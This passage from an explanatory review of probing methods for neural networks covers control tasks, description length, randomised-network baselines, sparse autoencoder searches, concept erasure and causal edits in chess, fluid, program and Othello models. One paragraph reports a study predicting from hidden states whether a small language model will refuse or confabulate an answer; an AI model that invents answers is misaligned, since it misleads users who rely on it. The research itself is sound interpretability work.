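Hewitt and Liang also looked for ways to stop a probe from memorising. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the tagging probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

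Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly more accurate tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). This is probably because words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise tags.

A researcher can adapt the same idea to numerical quantities. In the y = wx example, they could round y₁ to the nearest whole number and give each rounded value its own random "multiplier". If the probe predicts these random values as well as it predicts w, its score on w is weak evidence that the network computed w. But high selectivity, meaning a much better score on w than on the random values, doesn't prove that the network computed w. If x₁ hardly varies, a linear probe can predict w from a copy of y₁ and still fail on the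 random values, which gives a false positive.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed another measure in 2020, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They ask how many bits it would take to send all the labels to somebody who already has the hidden states. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits for each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain it on everything sent so far and continue in the same way. The total is

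t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p

where p is the probability that the latest probe gave to each later label before seeing it.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each saying whether a chess player is weak or strong. Probes on two networks start out guessing and then reach 90% accuracy, the first after 100 examples and the second after 400. Encoding a label takes 1 bit when the probe guesses, and an average of 0.47 bits when it predicts with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The labels therefore take about 520 bits with the first network and 680 with the second. Accuracy at the end of training would not distinguish the two networks. Random labels take many bits to encode because the probe has to see so many examples before it can predict them.

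Description length is one precise way to define ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues left undefined. A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to describe the probe. Voita and Titov found that both versions gave more stable results than accuracy when they changed the probe's settings. But like selectivity, description length does not show whether the quantity was already easy to extract from the input.

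### When control tasks rank probes wrongly

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared control tasks with a different test and got the opposite answer. They tagged words using hidden states from the language model GPT-2, first with a linear probe and then with a small neural network. For a third method, they froze GPT-2's weights and put 200 trainable vectors in front of the sentence to prompt the model to output the tag next. They also ran all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where a good probe should find very little.

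| Method | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity | Accuracy on real tags, randomised GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three because it learns random tags so well. But on the randomised network it barely beats the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so by that test it learns the least by itself.

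This happens because accuracy on a control task also depends on the network. When Li and colleagues repeated the control task on the randomised GPT-2, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting and from 69.6% to 45.7% for the small neural network. Training had made it easier to tell from the hidden states which word was present, which helped all three methods memorise the random tags. Selectivity therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity.

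The test with random weights can also mislead. The trainable vectors in front of the sentence have to act through all of GPT-2's layers, and random layers may make them hard to train. A low score would then be weak evidence that the method itself learns little of the task. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but leave the question open. Control tasks are most useful for comparing probes of the same kind on the same hidden states.

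### Comparing with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is the untrained BERT whose hidden states seemed to reveal the sentiment of film reviews. That demonstration used only 300 sentences and also tested many components of the hidden states without this correction.

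The paper distinguishes four ways such an analysis can go wrong. The first is estimation error, where the result would change with another sample or random seed, or disappear after a correction for multiple tests. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe predicts the number of a day from its place on a circle. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as concluding that a quantity is computed because it is decodable. The film review example involves both estimation error and this mismatch.

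To guard against the mismatch, the paper proposes a formal test. Researchers make B copies of the network with random weights, run the whole analysis on each copy and compare the scores with the score of the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 copies it is 0.0099.

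The results change a good deal when the trained network is compared with random networks instead of random guessing. In a test with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random copies, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. No layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers had a larger lead over them. In part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

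A third experiment probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. The random copies kept the trained input vectors, and only the layers above them had random weights. A linear probe on the input vectors reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 times the spread of the random results. That is overwhelming statistical evidence that the difference is real, but the improvement in R² was modest because the spread was small.

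The fall from 0.45 to 0.38 shows that random layers can make a quantity harder to read. A trained layer could therefore beat them and still be no better than the input, so researchers also need the raw-input baseline to show that a network has computed a quantity.

Different ways of randomising a network test different things. Randomising the input vectors along with the later layers makes the comparison include everything the network learned in training, while keeping the trained input vectors isolates the contribution of the later layers. Rotating the hidden states at random is a useful check on claims about single units, but it makes no difference to a linear probe fitted with the penalty described above, because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

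Karvonen compared a trained network with a single random copy, as did Chen and colleagues. With only one copy, the formal test cannot give a p-value below 0.5. The differences they found are so large that a second random copy is unlikely to remove them, but confirming this with the test would require more copies.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* combines several of these checks to test a linear probe for absolute pins in a chess network with 270 million weights. A piece is in an absolute pin when it may not move because doing so would expose its own king. The probe did much better than a probe on the raw board, a probe on an untrained network and a probe with random labels. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that the network has turned the board into a form from which pins are easier to read. The paper still warns that a probe's accuracy can overstate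 how much the network's behaviour depends on what the probe finds.

### Searching through thousands of features

A probe can only find a quantity that somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that needs no such labels. Researchers train it to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and the d's are the learned directions. The f's, called features, measure how much of each direction is present, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, but the features are unlabelled, so researchers have to search for one that matches the quantity of interest.

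Such a search will find matches by chance. If none of 1,000 features is related to a quantity, about 50 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A shuffling test instead puts the quantity's values in random order, which breaks their link to the features, and then measures how large the correlations are.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, searched in this way through Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion weights that predicts the motion of fluids and similar systems. They looked at simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl up into vortices. Their sparse autoencoder split the hidden states of a middle layer into 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. The quantity they looked for was enstrophy, a measure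 of how much the fluid is spinning:

enstrophy = ∫ ω² dx

where ω is the local rate of rotation and the integral covers the whole area of the fluid. Walrus receives the velocity of the fluid, from which enstrophy can be calculated, but not enstrophy itself.

For each feature, they added up its activity over the whole area at each moment and calculated the rank correlation between this total and the enstrophy in one simulation. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise and fall together. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, well above the significance threshold of 0.30, which was the 99th percentile of the correlations from 100 random shuffles of the enstrophy values.

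About 10% of all the features also correlated with enstrophy, or 6% by another count in the paper, which works out to between 1,350 and 2,250 features. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, chance would explain no more than about 225. Most of these correlations are therefore real, but it's hard to believe that Walrus has more than a thousand separate features for enstrophy. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does little to distinguish one feature from another.

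A likely reason is that the shuffling test is too easy to pass. Enstrophy changes gradually as a flow develops, and so do many other quantities, such as the sharpness of the boundaries between layers or the number of vortices. Any two quantities that decline steadily through a simulation have a rank correlation of 1, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Shuffling destroys this gradual change along with any special connection to enstrophy, so a feature can pass the test merely by changing gradually. A repeat of the search, apparently using the rate at which enstrophy changes, gave a best correlation of 0.50 against a threshold of 0.48.

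A better comparison would keep the gradual change. For example, researchers could correlate each feature with the enstrophy curve from a different simulation. If a feature matches that curve as well as the one from its own simulation, it is probably following a general trend.

The size of the correlation matters as well as its significance. A rank correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ranks. The best feature's correlation of 0.85 is somewhat inflated by chance, because it is the largest of 22,528 correlations. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the feature on one set of simulations and measuring its correlation on another.

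Total activity also doesn't show where in the fluid a feature is active. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald mapped the leading features, some were active in clear regions, such as the channels between the sliding layers. Features selected across all the simulations were active in strikingly similar places in two simulations at time step 15, although the fluid was five times more viscous in one than in the other. The resemblance did not last at later steps, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one step to the next. These changes may come from Walrus itself, from the sparse autoencoder, or from the choice of a single layer. Sparse autoencoders can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights.

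## Ruling out observable features that correlate with the quantity

Even if a probe does far better than it would on random labels (a control task) or a randomised network, it may have found only an observable feature of the input that correlates with the candidate quantity.

### How much a correlated observable explains

In the y = wx task, suppose a researcher draws w uniformly between 1 and 5 and x₁ uniformly between 1.6 and 2.4. The correlation between y₁ and w is then about 0.95. The R² of a linear probe with one input is the square of the correlation between that input and the target, so a probe for w will reach an R² of about 0.90 on a network that stores y₁ and never divides it by x₁.

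To see whether the hidden state contains anything more, the researcher can fit w twice, first from the observable o alone and then from o and the hidden state h together. The partial R² is the share of the leftover variance that h explains:

partial R² = (R²(o,h) − R²(o)) / (1 − R²(o))

If the joint fit reaches 0.93, this is

(0.93 − 0.9025) / (1 − 0.9025) = 0.0275 / 0.0975 = 0.28

The hidden state therefore explains 28% of the variance in w that y₁ leaves unexplained. As with any probe, both fits need to be scored on problems that were not used to fit them.

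A partial R² of 0.28 rules out a hidden state that holds only y₁, but it does not show that the network divides, because a weighted sum of y₁ and x₁ predicts w with an R² of 0.987 in this range. A hidden state with y₁ and an imprecise copy of x₁ could therefore easily reach 0.93. A curved function of y₁ might also predict w slightly better than y₁ itself, which the researcher can check by adding y₁² and y₁³ to the first fit.

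*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why probing h alone and subtracting the observable's score can mislead. Suppose h contains only the part of w that y₁ fails to predict. A probe on h alone then has an R² of 0.0975, far below y₁'s 0.9025, although h supplies exactly what y₁ lacks and the partial R² is 1.

They found a mild case of this in ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang had probed for parts of speech. By subtraction, the first layer gained 0.20 bits over the input word vectors and the second gained 0.16. When the probes for both layers also received the input vectors, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit relative to the first was information that the word vectors already supplied.

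The formula for partial R² also assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is false when the input does not fully determine the quantity. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) replaces the 1 in the denominator with a ceiling, the best R² achievable from the full input. If the ceiling in the example were 0.94, the hidden state would explain 0.0275/0.0375, or 73%, of the predictable variance that y₁ leaves unexplained.

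Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies from study to study, which is not given in its input. On test data where measurement noise mattered more, the R² of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the lower R² does not by itself indicate a failure of the network's representation. The probe recovered 78% of the range between baseline and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The ceiling was known exactly here, but in most networks researchers have to estimate it, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is.

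### The raw-input baseline

The example shows why a baseline should use the whole input. A probe with an R² of 0.93 seems to have found something if the baseline is y₁ alone, which scores 0.90. But a linear probe on x₁ and y₁ together scores 0.987, so the first probe has found nothing that isn't easier to get from the raw numbers.

The two probes also need to be equally flexible. A probe that is itself a small neural network can learn to divide, so it could predict w almost perfectly from the raw numbers. Comparing such a probe on the hidden state with a linear probe on the input would attribute the probe's own division to the network. Swapping the two probes would hide a division that the network did perform. Even two linear probes differ in flexibility if one reads a hidden state of 512 numbers and the other reads three inputs, since the first has many more weights to adjust. Running the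 baseline probe on a randomised network of the same width helps, because it then reads just as many numbers.

A language model's raw input is text, so a reasonable baseline is a classifier that uses only which words the prompt contains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden-state probes with baselines of this kind on three questions, including whether the model will answer correctly and whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ended. In predicting correct answers, the hidden state improved on the best text baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is less than the variation between test splits. In identifying questions about later events, the probe was right 98.2% of the time, but the text alone gives 94–95%, mostly because the questions mention a year.

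The third question is whether the model will refuse to answer or make something up. Here the hidden state added 7.4 points, about four times the variation between splits. The model's own computation determines which it does, so the late hidden states must contain some trace of the outcome.

A baseline built from one feature is much weaker. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, the probe had a ranking score of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone and 0.5 for chance. The paper also reports a version of the probe that subtracts the linear effect of prompt length, number by number. These comparisons address length, but the wording of even a short prompt can reveal that a task is hard. A text baseline would cover more of these clues.

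The choice of baseline can overturn well-known results. Garg re-examined four claims about what language models represent: geography, the Othello board, truth, and user demographics. Some held up against a baseline computed from the input text, but the text largely explained others.

### Separating the quantity from the observable

Researchers can choose inputs that do not have the correlation instead of correcting for it afterwards. In the example, they could draw w and y₁ independently and set x₁ = y₁/w. A probe trained on these problems cannot use y₁ alone to predict w.

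Even when the problems are chosen so that log w is uncorrelated with log y₁, a probe for w can gain by reading x₁, which is small when w is large. If log w and log y₁ are independent and equally spread, log x₁ has a correlation of −0.71 with log w. Since log w = log y₁ − log x₁, no set of problems can make log w uncorrelated with both. Decorrelation rules out only the observables it is applied to, and it sometimes strengthens the correlation with another. It also cannot separate two quantities that are functions of each other, as pressure and internal energy are in some fluid models.

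The new problems may also fall outside the network's training range. If the probe fails on them, the network itself may be failing too, so researchers should check its outputs on the same problems.

In language tasks, researchers usually decorrelate the quantity from observable features by writing custom inputs. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how language models assign blame. They wrote short stories from templates and varied whether a character acted deliberately, acted freely or could have foreseen the harm, as far as the characters' roles allowed. They tested each probe on a type of story absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by recognising a familiar plot.

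Another approach is to train the probe on the ordinary data and test it on conflict cases, which are pairs of problems where the one with the larger quantity has the smaller observable. For example, one problem might have w = 3.5 and x₁ = 1.6, so y₁ = 5.6, and the other w = 3 and x₁ = 2.4, so y₁ = 7.2. A probe that reads w will rank the first problem higher, while one that reads y₁ will rank the second higher. Conflict cases should not be the only test, since a probe whose output falls as y₁ rises would also rank every such pair correctly.

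The most direct test is to edit an input so that only the observable feature or only the quantity changes. Multiplying both x₁ and y₁ by 1.1 changes y₁ but not w, so the output of a probe for w should stay the same. Changing x₁ while keeping y₁ fixed changes w, so the probe's output should change. This tests the probe on each problem separately, without assuming anything about how the observable and the quantity vary together.

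### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses all three approaches to test how far a probe's accuracy shows what it measures. The paper starts with a proof by example. Let T be the target, which is 0 or 1, and let N be a correlated feature, also 0 or 1. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every input with T = 1 scores at least 1 and every input with T = 0 scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank every positive case above every negative one. Accuracy on T cannot distinguish the two scores, even though s₂ changes with N when T is fixed.

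Klein then looked for the same problem in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings. In each setting, Klein trained 70 linear probes of several standard kinds, across seven layers, on samples in which the target and the correlated feature agreed 90% of the time. Klein selected the probes whose ranking scores were statistically equivalent to the best score, within a margin of 0.01, and then edited the texts to change only the correlated feature. The effect size is the average change in a probe's score divided by the average gap between the scores of the target's two classes. For the score T + αN, it equals α.

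| Texts | Target | Correlated feature | Effect of changing only the feature (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Use of "not", "never" and similar words | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Use of the first person | 0.11 to 0.22 |

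On restaurant reviews, the best probe for service had a ranking score of 0.966. But rewriting what a review says about the food moved the service score most of the way from one class to the other (an effect of 0.83). For Gemma, the effect ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. Probes with ranking scores within 0.01 of Qwen's best scored only 0.44 to 0.69 on conflict cases, where the reviewer liked the food but not the service or the reverse.

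Checking that the probes respond to their target would not have revealed this, because every near-best probe moved by roughly the full gap between classes when the edits changed the opinion of the service. More accurate probes also did not consistently rely less on the correlated feature. Across settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and reliance ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

In the product reviews, negation is naturally linked to sentiment, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. The first person has practically no link to sentiment, appearing in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. When the training samples tied either feature to sentiment, the probes came to rely on the first person at least as much as on negation. The reliance therefore comes from the training sample, and a researcher can create a false positive by choosing a sample in which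 two unrelated features happen to occur together.

Retraining the probes on samples with no correlation removed most of the effect. In the last three settings, the average shift was never more than 0.08 in either direction. On restaurant reviews, the average shift for Qwen still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, and changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The median absolute change was 0.25, compared with 0.06 when Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, although those edits were smaller. The effect probably remains because the directions for food and service in the hidden states largely overlap (their cosine is between 0.65 and 0.83), and balanced training data cannot remove that overlap.

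Choosing a probe by its score on conflict cases also helped. For Qwen on restaurant reviews, it reduced the effect from 0.69 to 0.54 and lowered the ranking score by only 0.012. The choice matters because, in a separately reported setting with correlated training data, the most accurate probes for toxic comments tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

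Klein lists several limits. Each setting tests one named feature, so a probe that passes may still depend on another. Two language models judged whether the edits had changed only what they should, and they often disagreed. Two other language models judged 12–22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits to be faulty, for instance because "one-of-a-kind" had become the weaker "not ordinary". The study covers only linear probes on two fairly small models.

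The test also measures what a probe's score tracks in the text, not what the model computes. A probe that confuses food with service may be a bad probe of a model that distinguishes them. Failing the test therefore removes a piece of evidence for the quantity without providing evidence against it.

### Erasing the observable before probing

Researchers can also remove an observable from the hidden state and probe what is left. In an older method, iterative null-space projection, they train a linear probe for the observable, delete the direction the probe uses, and repeat until no linear probe can predict the observable.

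*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that deleting the direction a probe learns for an observable feature can also damage the quantity of interest. Suppose one entry of the hidden state perfectly separates the two classes of the observable, and another entry holds the quantity. A probe for the observable needs only the first entry, but common training methods favour a wide gap between the classes. If the second entry agrees with the labels on the cases nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the gap. The trained probe therefore uses both entries, and deleting its direction damages the quantity too.

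They tested this on classifiers that ignored the unwanted feature by construction, so removing the feature should have made no difference. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted feature was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation words were correlated with contradiction in the data, repeatedly removing the negation feature reduced the classifier to random guessing. Amnesic probing, a popular test, treats such a drop as a sign that the network was using the removed feature, which would have been the wrong conclusion here.

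Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a method that needs only one step and makes the smallest possible change. For a single observable o it amounts to

h′ = h − (ô − ō) × Cov(h, o) / Var(ô)

where ô is the best linear estimate of o from h, and ō is the mean of o. The formula subtracts from each entry of h whatever varies in proportion to ô. Afterwards no entry has any covariance with o, and no linear predictor can estimate o better than a constant guess, at least on the data used to fit the formula. When they erased parts of speech from BERT, their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

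Exactly erasing a feature also removes part of any quantity correlated with it. Suppose a hidden state contains both w and y₁ perfectly, and their squared correlation is 0.9025. Erasing y₁ leaves only the part of w that is uncorrelated with y₁, so a linear probe for w can reach an R² of at most 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975. An R² of 0.09 after erasure would therefore be close to a perfect result, although it looks like a failure. A probe on a hidden state that contained only y₁ would score zero.

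*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for two-class labels that erasure can also introduce a new dependence on the observable. In its chest X-ray example, the diagnosis is a collapsed lung and the observable is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of patients with a tube have the condition, compared with 11% of those without. After erasure, any linear score must have the same average for patients with and without a tube. A score that still rises by 1 for patients with the condition can meet this requirement by falling by 0.77 for patients with a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score then depends on the tube, even though no linear probe could detect the tube across all the X-rays.

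Their solution is to erase the observable only within each class of the target. This removes a hidden state's record of the tube but not its record of the diagnosis. A similar approach by Klein reduced the effect of changing only the gender in the biographies from 0.22 to 0.07 with no loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it.

All these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. A network might also store y₁ along a curve, and a neural probe could recover it after linear erasure and use it to predict w. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the hidden state, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

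### Predicting the hidden state from competing features

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by predicting the hidden state from a list of features. They then drop each feature in turn and refit. If the prediction gets worse, the dropped feature accounts for something in the hidden state that the other features do not.

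The main measure is unexplained variance, or 1 − R². In the y = wx task, the researcher would predict the hidden state from x₁, x₂, y₁ and w, then again without w. If the network stores only copies of its inputs, dropping w should not change the unexplained variance.

A probe can read grammatical categories from many language models, but most words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may only be recognising words. Researchers tested this by predicting the hidden states of BERT and two versions of a speech network called wav2vec2 from both word vectors and grammatical features. Removing the grammatical features made the predictions worse in all three networks, though removing the word vectors had a larger effect. Word identity, as measured by those vectors, therefore cannot explain everything the grammar probes find.

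The method can also show that an easily decoded feature accounts for little of the hidden state. An ordinary probe on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet dropping speech sounds from the predictors made the hidden states harder to predict than dropping the speaker did. In the top layers of a version retrained to recognise speakers, the speaker's identity accounted for almost everything. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there, but dropping them barely affected how well the hidden states could be predicted.

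A quantity that accounts for a small share of the variance can still be important, since later layers may use a direction in which the hidden state varies very little. A quantity could also seem to be present when it isn't. For example, if the hidden state contained y₁² but not w, adding w to a linear prediction would still improve it, because w and y₁² both depend on x₁ and y₁ in ways that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Shen and colleagues also warn that richer sets of features tend to get more credit, and that the results depend on which features are included.

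### Changing what a program means

Sometimes a probe could work out the quantity from a record of the input held in the network, even if the network doesn't compute the quantity itself. Jin and Rinard (2023) faced this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, which studies a language model that writes programs for a simulated robot on a grid. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after running a program, followed by the program itself. The programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker. The training data never included the intermediate grids produced as the program ran.

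As the trained model wrote a program, probes used its hidden states to predict, after each command, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A two-layer neural probe reached 82.3% accuracy. But the hidden states might contain only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to run the program itself.

To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and hidden states but changed what the commands mean. In one version they swapped left and right, and in the other they gave all five commands new meanings. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would go under the new meanings. If the hidden states contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn to predict this equally well under either the original or the new meanings. A control task with random labels could not test this, because random labels do not follow from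 the commands under any meaning.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents what the programs do. The control also revealed a false positive early in training, when the model wrote very repetitive programs, at one stage the same nine commands regardless of the task. The probes scored well on these programs, but they did equally well when the meanings of left and right were swapped, so the scores reflected what the probes had learned rather than what the model represented.

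Changing all five meanings increases the number of commands that turn the robot from two to four. This makes its direction harder to work out from a list of commands, which may explain some of the larger drop. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and there the two-layer probe loses only 1.7 points. A small loss would also be expected if the model does track the robot, because the swapped path is usually a mirror image of the real one and a flexible probe can learn to reflect it.

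This control does not remove another correlated observable in the prompt, the grid after the program has run. That grid shows the robot's final position, which the later steps of a correct program lead to, so a copy of it helps to predict those steps under the original meanings. Under the changed meanings, the robot generally ends up somewhere else, so the copy helps much less. A model that kept only the commands and the final grid could therefore produce the same pattern of results. Adding the final grid to both probes would test this.

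### Why unnamed observables always remain

Each remedy requires a list of observables and accurate measurements of them. Suppose a hidden state contains only an observable that has a correlation of 0.95 with the quantity, but 10% of the variance in the researcher's measurements of that observable is error. The baseline R² falls from 0.9025 to 0.812, while the R² from the hidden state stays at 0.9025. The partial R² is 0.48, even though the network has stored only the observable. Measurement error matters little for prompt length, which anyone can count exactly, but it matters a good deal for features such as the difficulty of a question.

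Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, faced a related problem when testing whether language models had seen particular texts during training. A probe that separates seen from unseen texts will use any difference between them, including topic and date. Braun estimated the contribution of these surface differences and subtracted it. The method worked in simulations, where the measured surface feature was the true source of the differences, but in real text the feature was only a stand-in for that source. The correction also varied more than the random variation it was tested against, and allowing for this raised the p-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

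Even perfect measurements leave the observables that nobody has thought of. When the input fixes the quantity, the quantity is itself a function of the input, and countless other functions come close to it. For x₁ between 1.6 and 2.4, the expression

y₁ − x₁y₁/4

matches w to within 4% and predicts it with an R² of about 0.999, although it involves no division by x₁. A baseline made of x₁ and y₁ would not expose it, and neither would decorrelating w from y₁ within this range. One could fairly say that a network using this expression has computed w approximately. But at x₁ = 4 the expression is zero whatever w is, so the network would fail on problems where one that divides would succeed. A researcher who thought of the expression could test for it, and would then have to consider the next one.

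Statisticians who cannot rule out an unmeasured variable often ask how strong it would have to be to explain their result. *Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (2026), which concerns the health effects of mixtures of pollutants, measures that strength with a partial R² and calculates how far such a variable could shift the results. The same reasoning applies to a probe. If the baseline is 0.9025 and the joint fit is 0.93, a single overlooked observable would have to explain 28% of the remaining variance to account for the whole result. If the joint fit is 0.99, it would have to explain 90%. Few overlooked observables are likely to explain that much, but one that closely approximates the quantity would.

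## Editing the decoded quantity and watching the output

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the output depends on the decoded quantity. Testing this requires editing the quantity inside the network and checking that the output changes to match the new value. In the y = wx example, with x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, changing w from 3 to 4 should change the answer from 15 to 20. An answer of 500 would show only that the edit had disturbed something.

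### Making an edit and checking it

The simplest edit adds a vector to the hidden state:

h → h + αu

The researcher runs the network up to a chosen layer and adds αu to the hidden state at one or more positions, where u is a direction and α sets how far to move along it. She lets the remaining layers run as usual, then compares the output with the one that the quantity's new value implies.

One candidate for u is the vector of probe weights, a. The smallest change that raises a linear probe's reading by Δ is

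αu = Δa / ‖a‖²

Another candidate direction is a difference of averages, such as the average hidden state on problems where w is 4 minus the average where w is 3. Editing along it can have quite different effects from editing along a probe's weights. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, w + n and n, where n is another quantity the network uses. A probe can compute w by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Raising its output by 1 along these weights adds 0.5 to the first entry and subtracts 0.5 from the second, which raises w by 1 but also lowers n by 0.5. The difference of averages is (1, 0) if n is uncorrelated with w, so adding it changes only w. But if n tends to be larger when w is larger, the averages also differ in n, and the edit changes both.

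An edit needs several controls. Running the network without the edit shows how often it gives the target answer anyway. Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit shows whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. The researcher should also try a different target. For example, changing w to 2 should give 10, not 20. She should also check that behaviour unrelated to w stays the same.

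In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) applied such controls to a network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They edited its hidden state once to change a disc's velocity, then let it predict the next 12 steps without further observations. An edit confined to four of the 192 dimensions put the disc on roughly the right new course and passed the controls. Edits to a disc's position failed the controls for specificity. The training data included trajectories with altered velocities, so this network was probably better prepared for velocity edits than most would be.

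### The board in an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The input listed only the squares played, not the board or the rules. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

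A small neural probe read the contents of the squares with 1.7% error at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a randomised network. Li and colleagues then edited the hidden state to change one disc. They did this in small steps, each chosen to bring the probe's reading closer to the new board, because their probe was nonlinear and gave them no single direction to add. They made these edits at the latest move, in the fourth layer and every layer after it.

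For a new board with N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Measured against the new board, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors and the edited ones averaged 0.12. Each illegal move among the N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

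Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. The edits reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised what follows such boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from the contents of the squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered the "mine" and "yours" labelling that makes linear probes succeed. This gave them a direction for each state a square can be in. Adding the right direction at every layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Li and colleagues' search adapts its changes to each hidden state, so the search itself might contribute to the result. A method that adds the same direction in every game can contribute much less.

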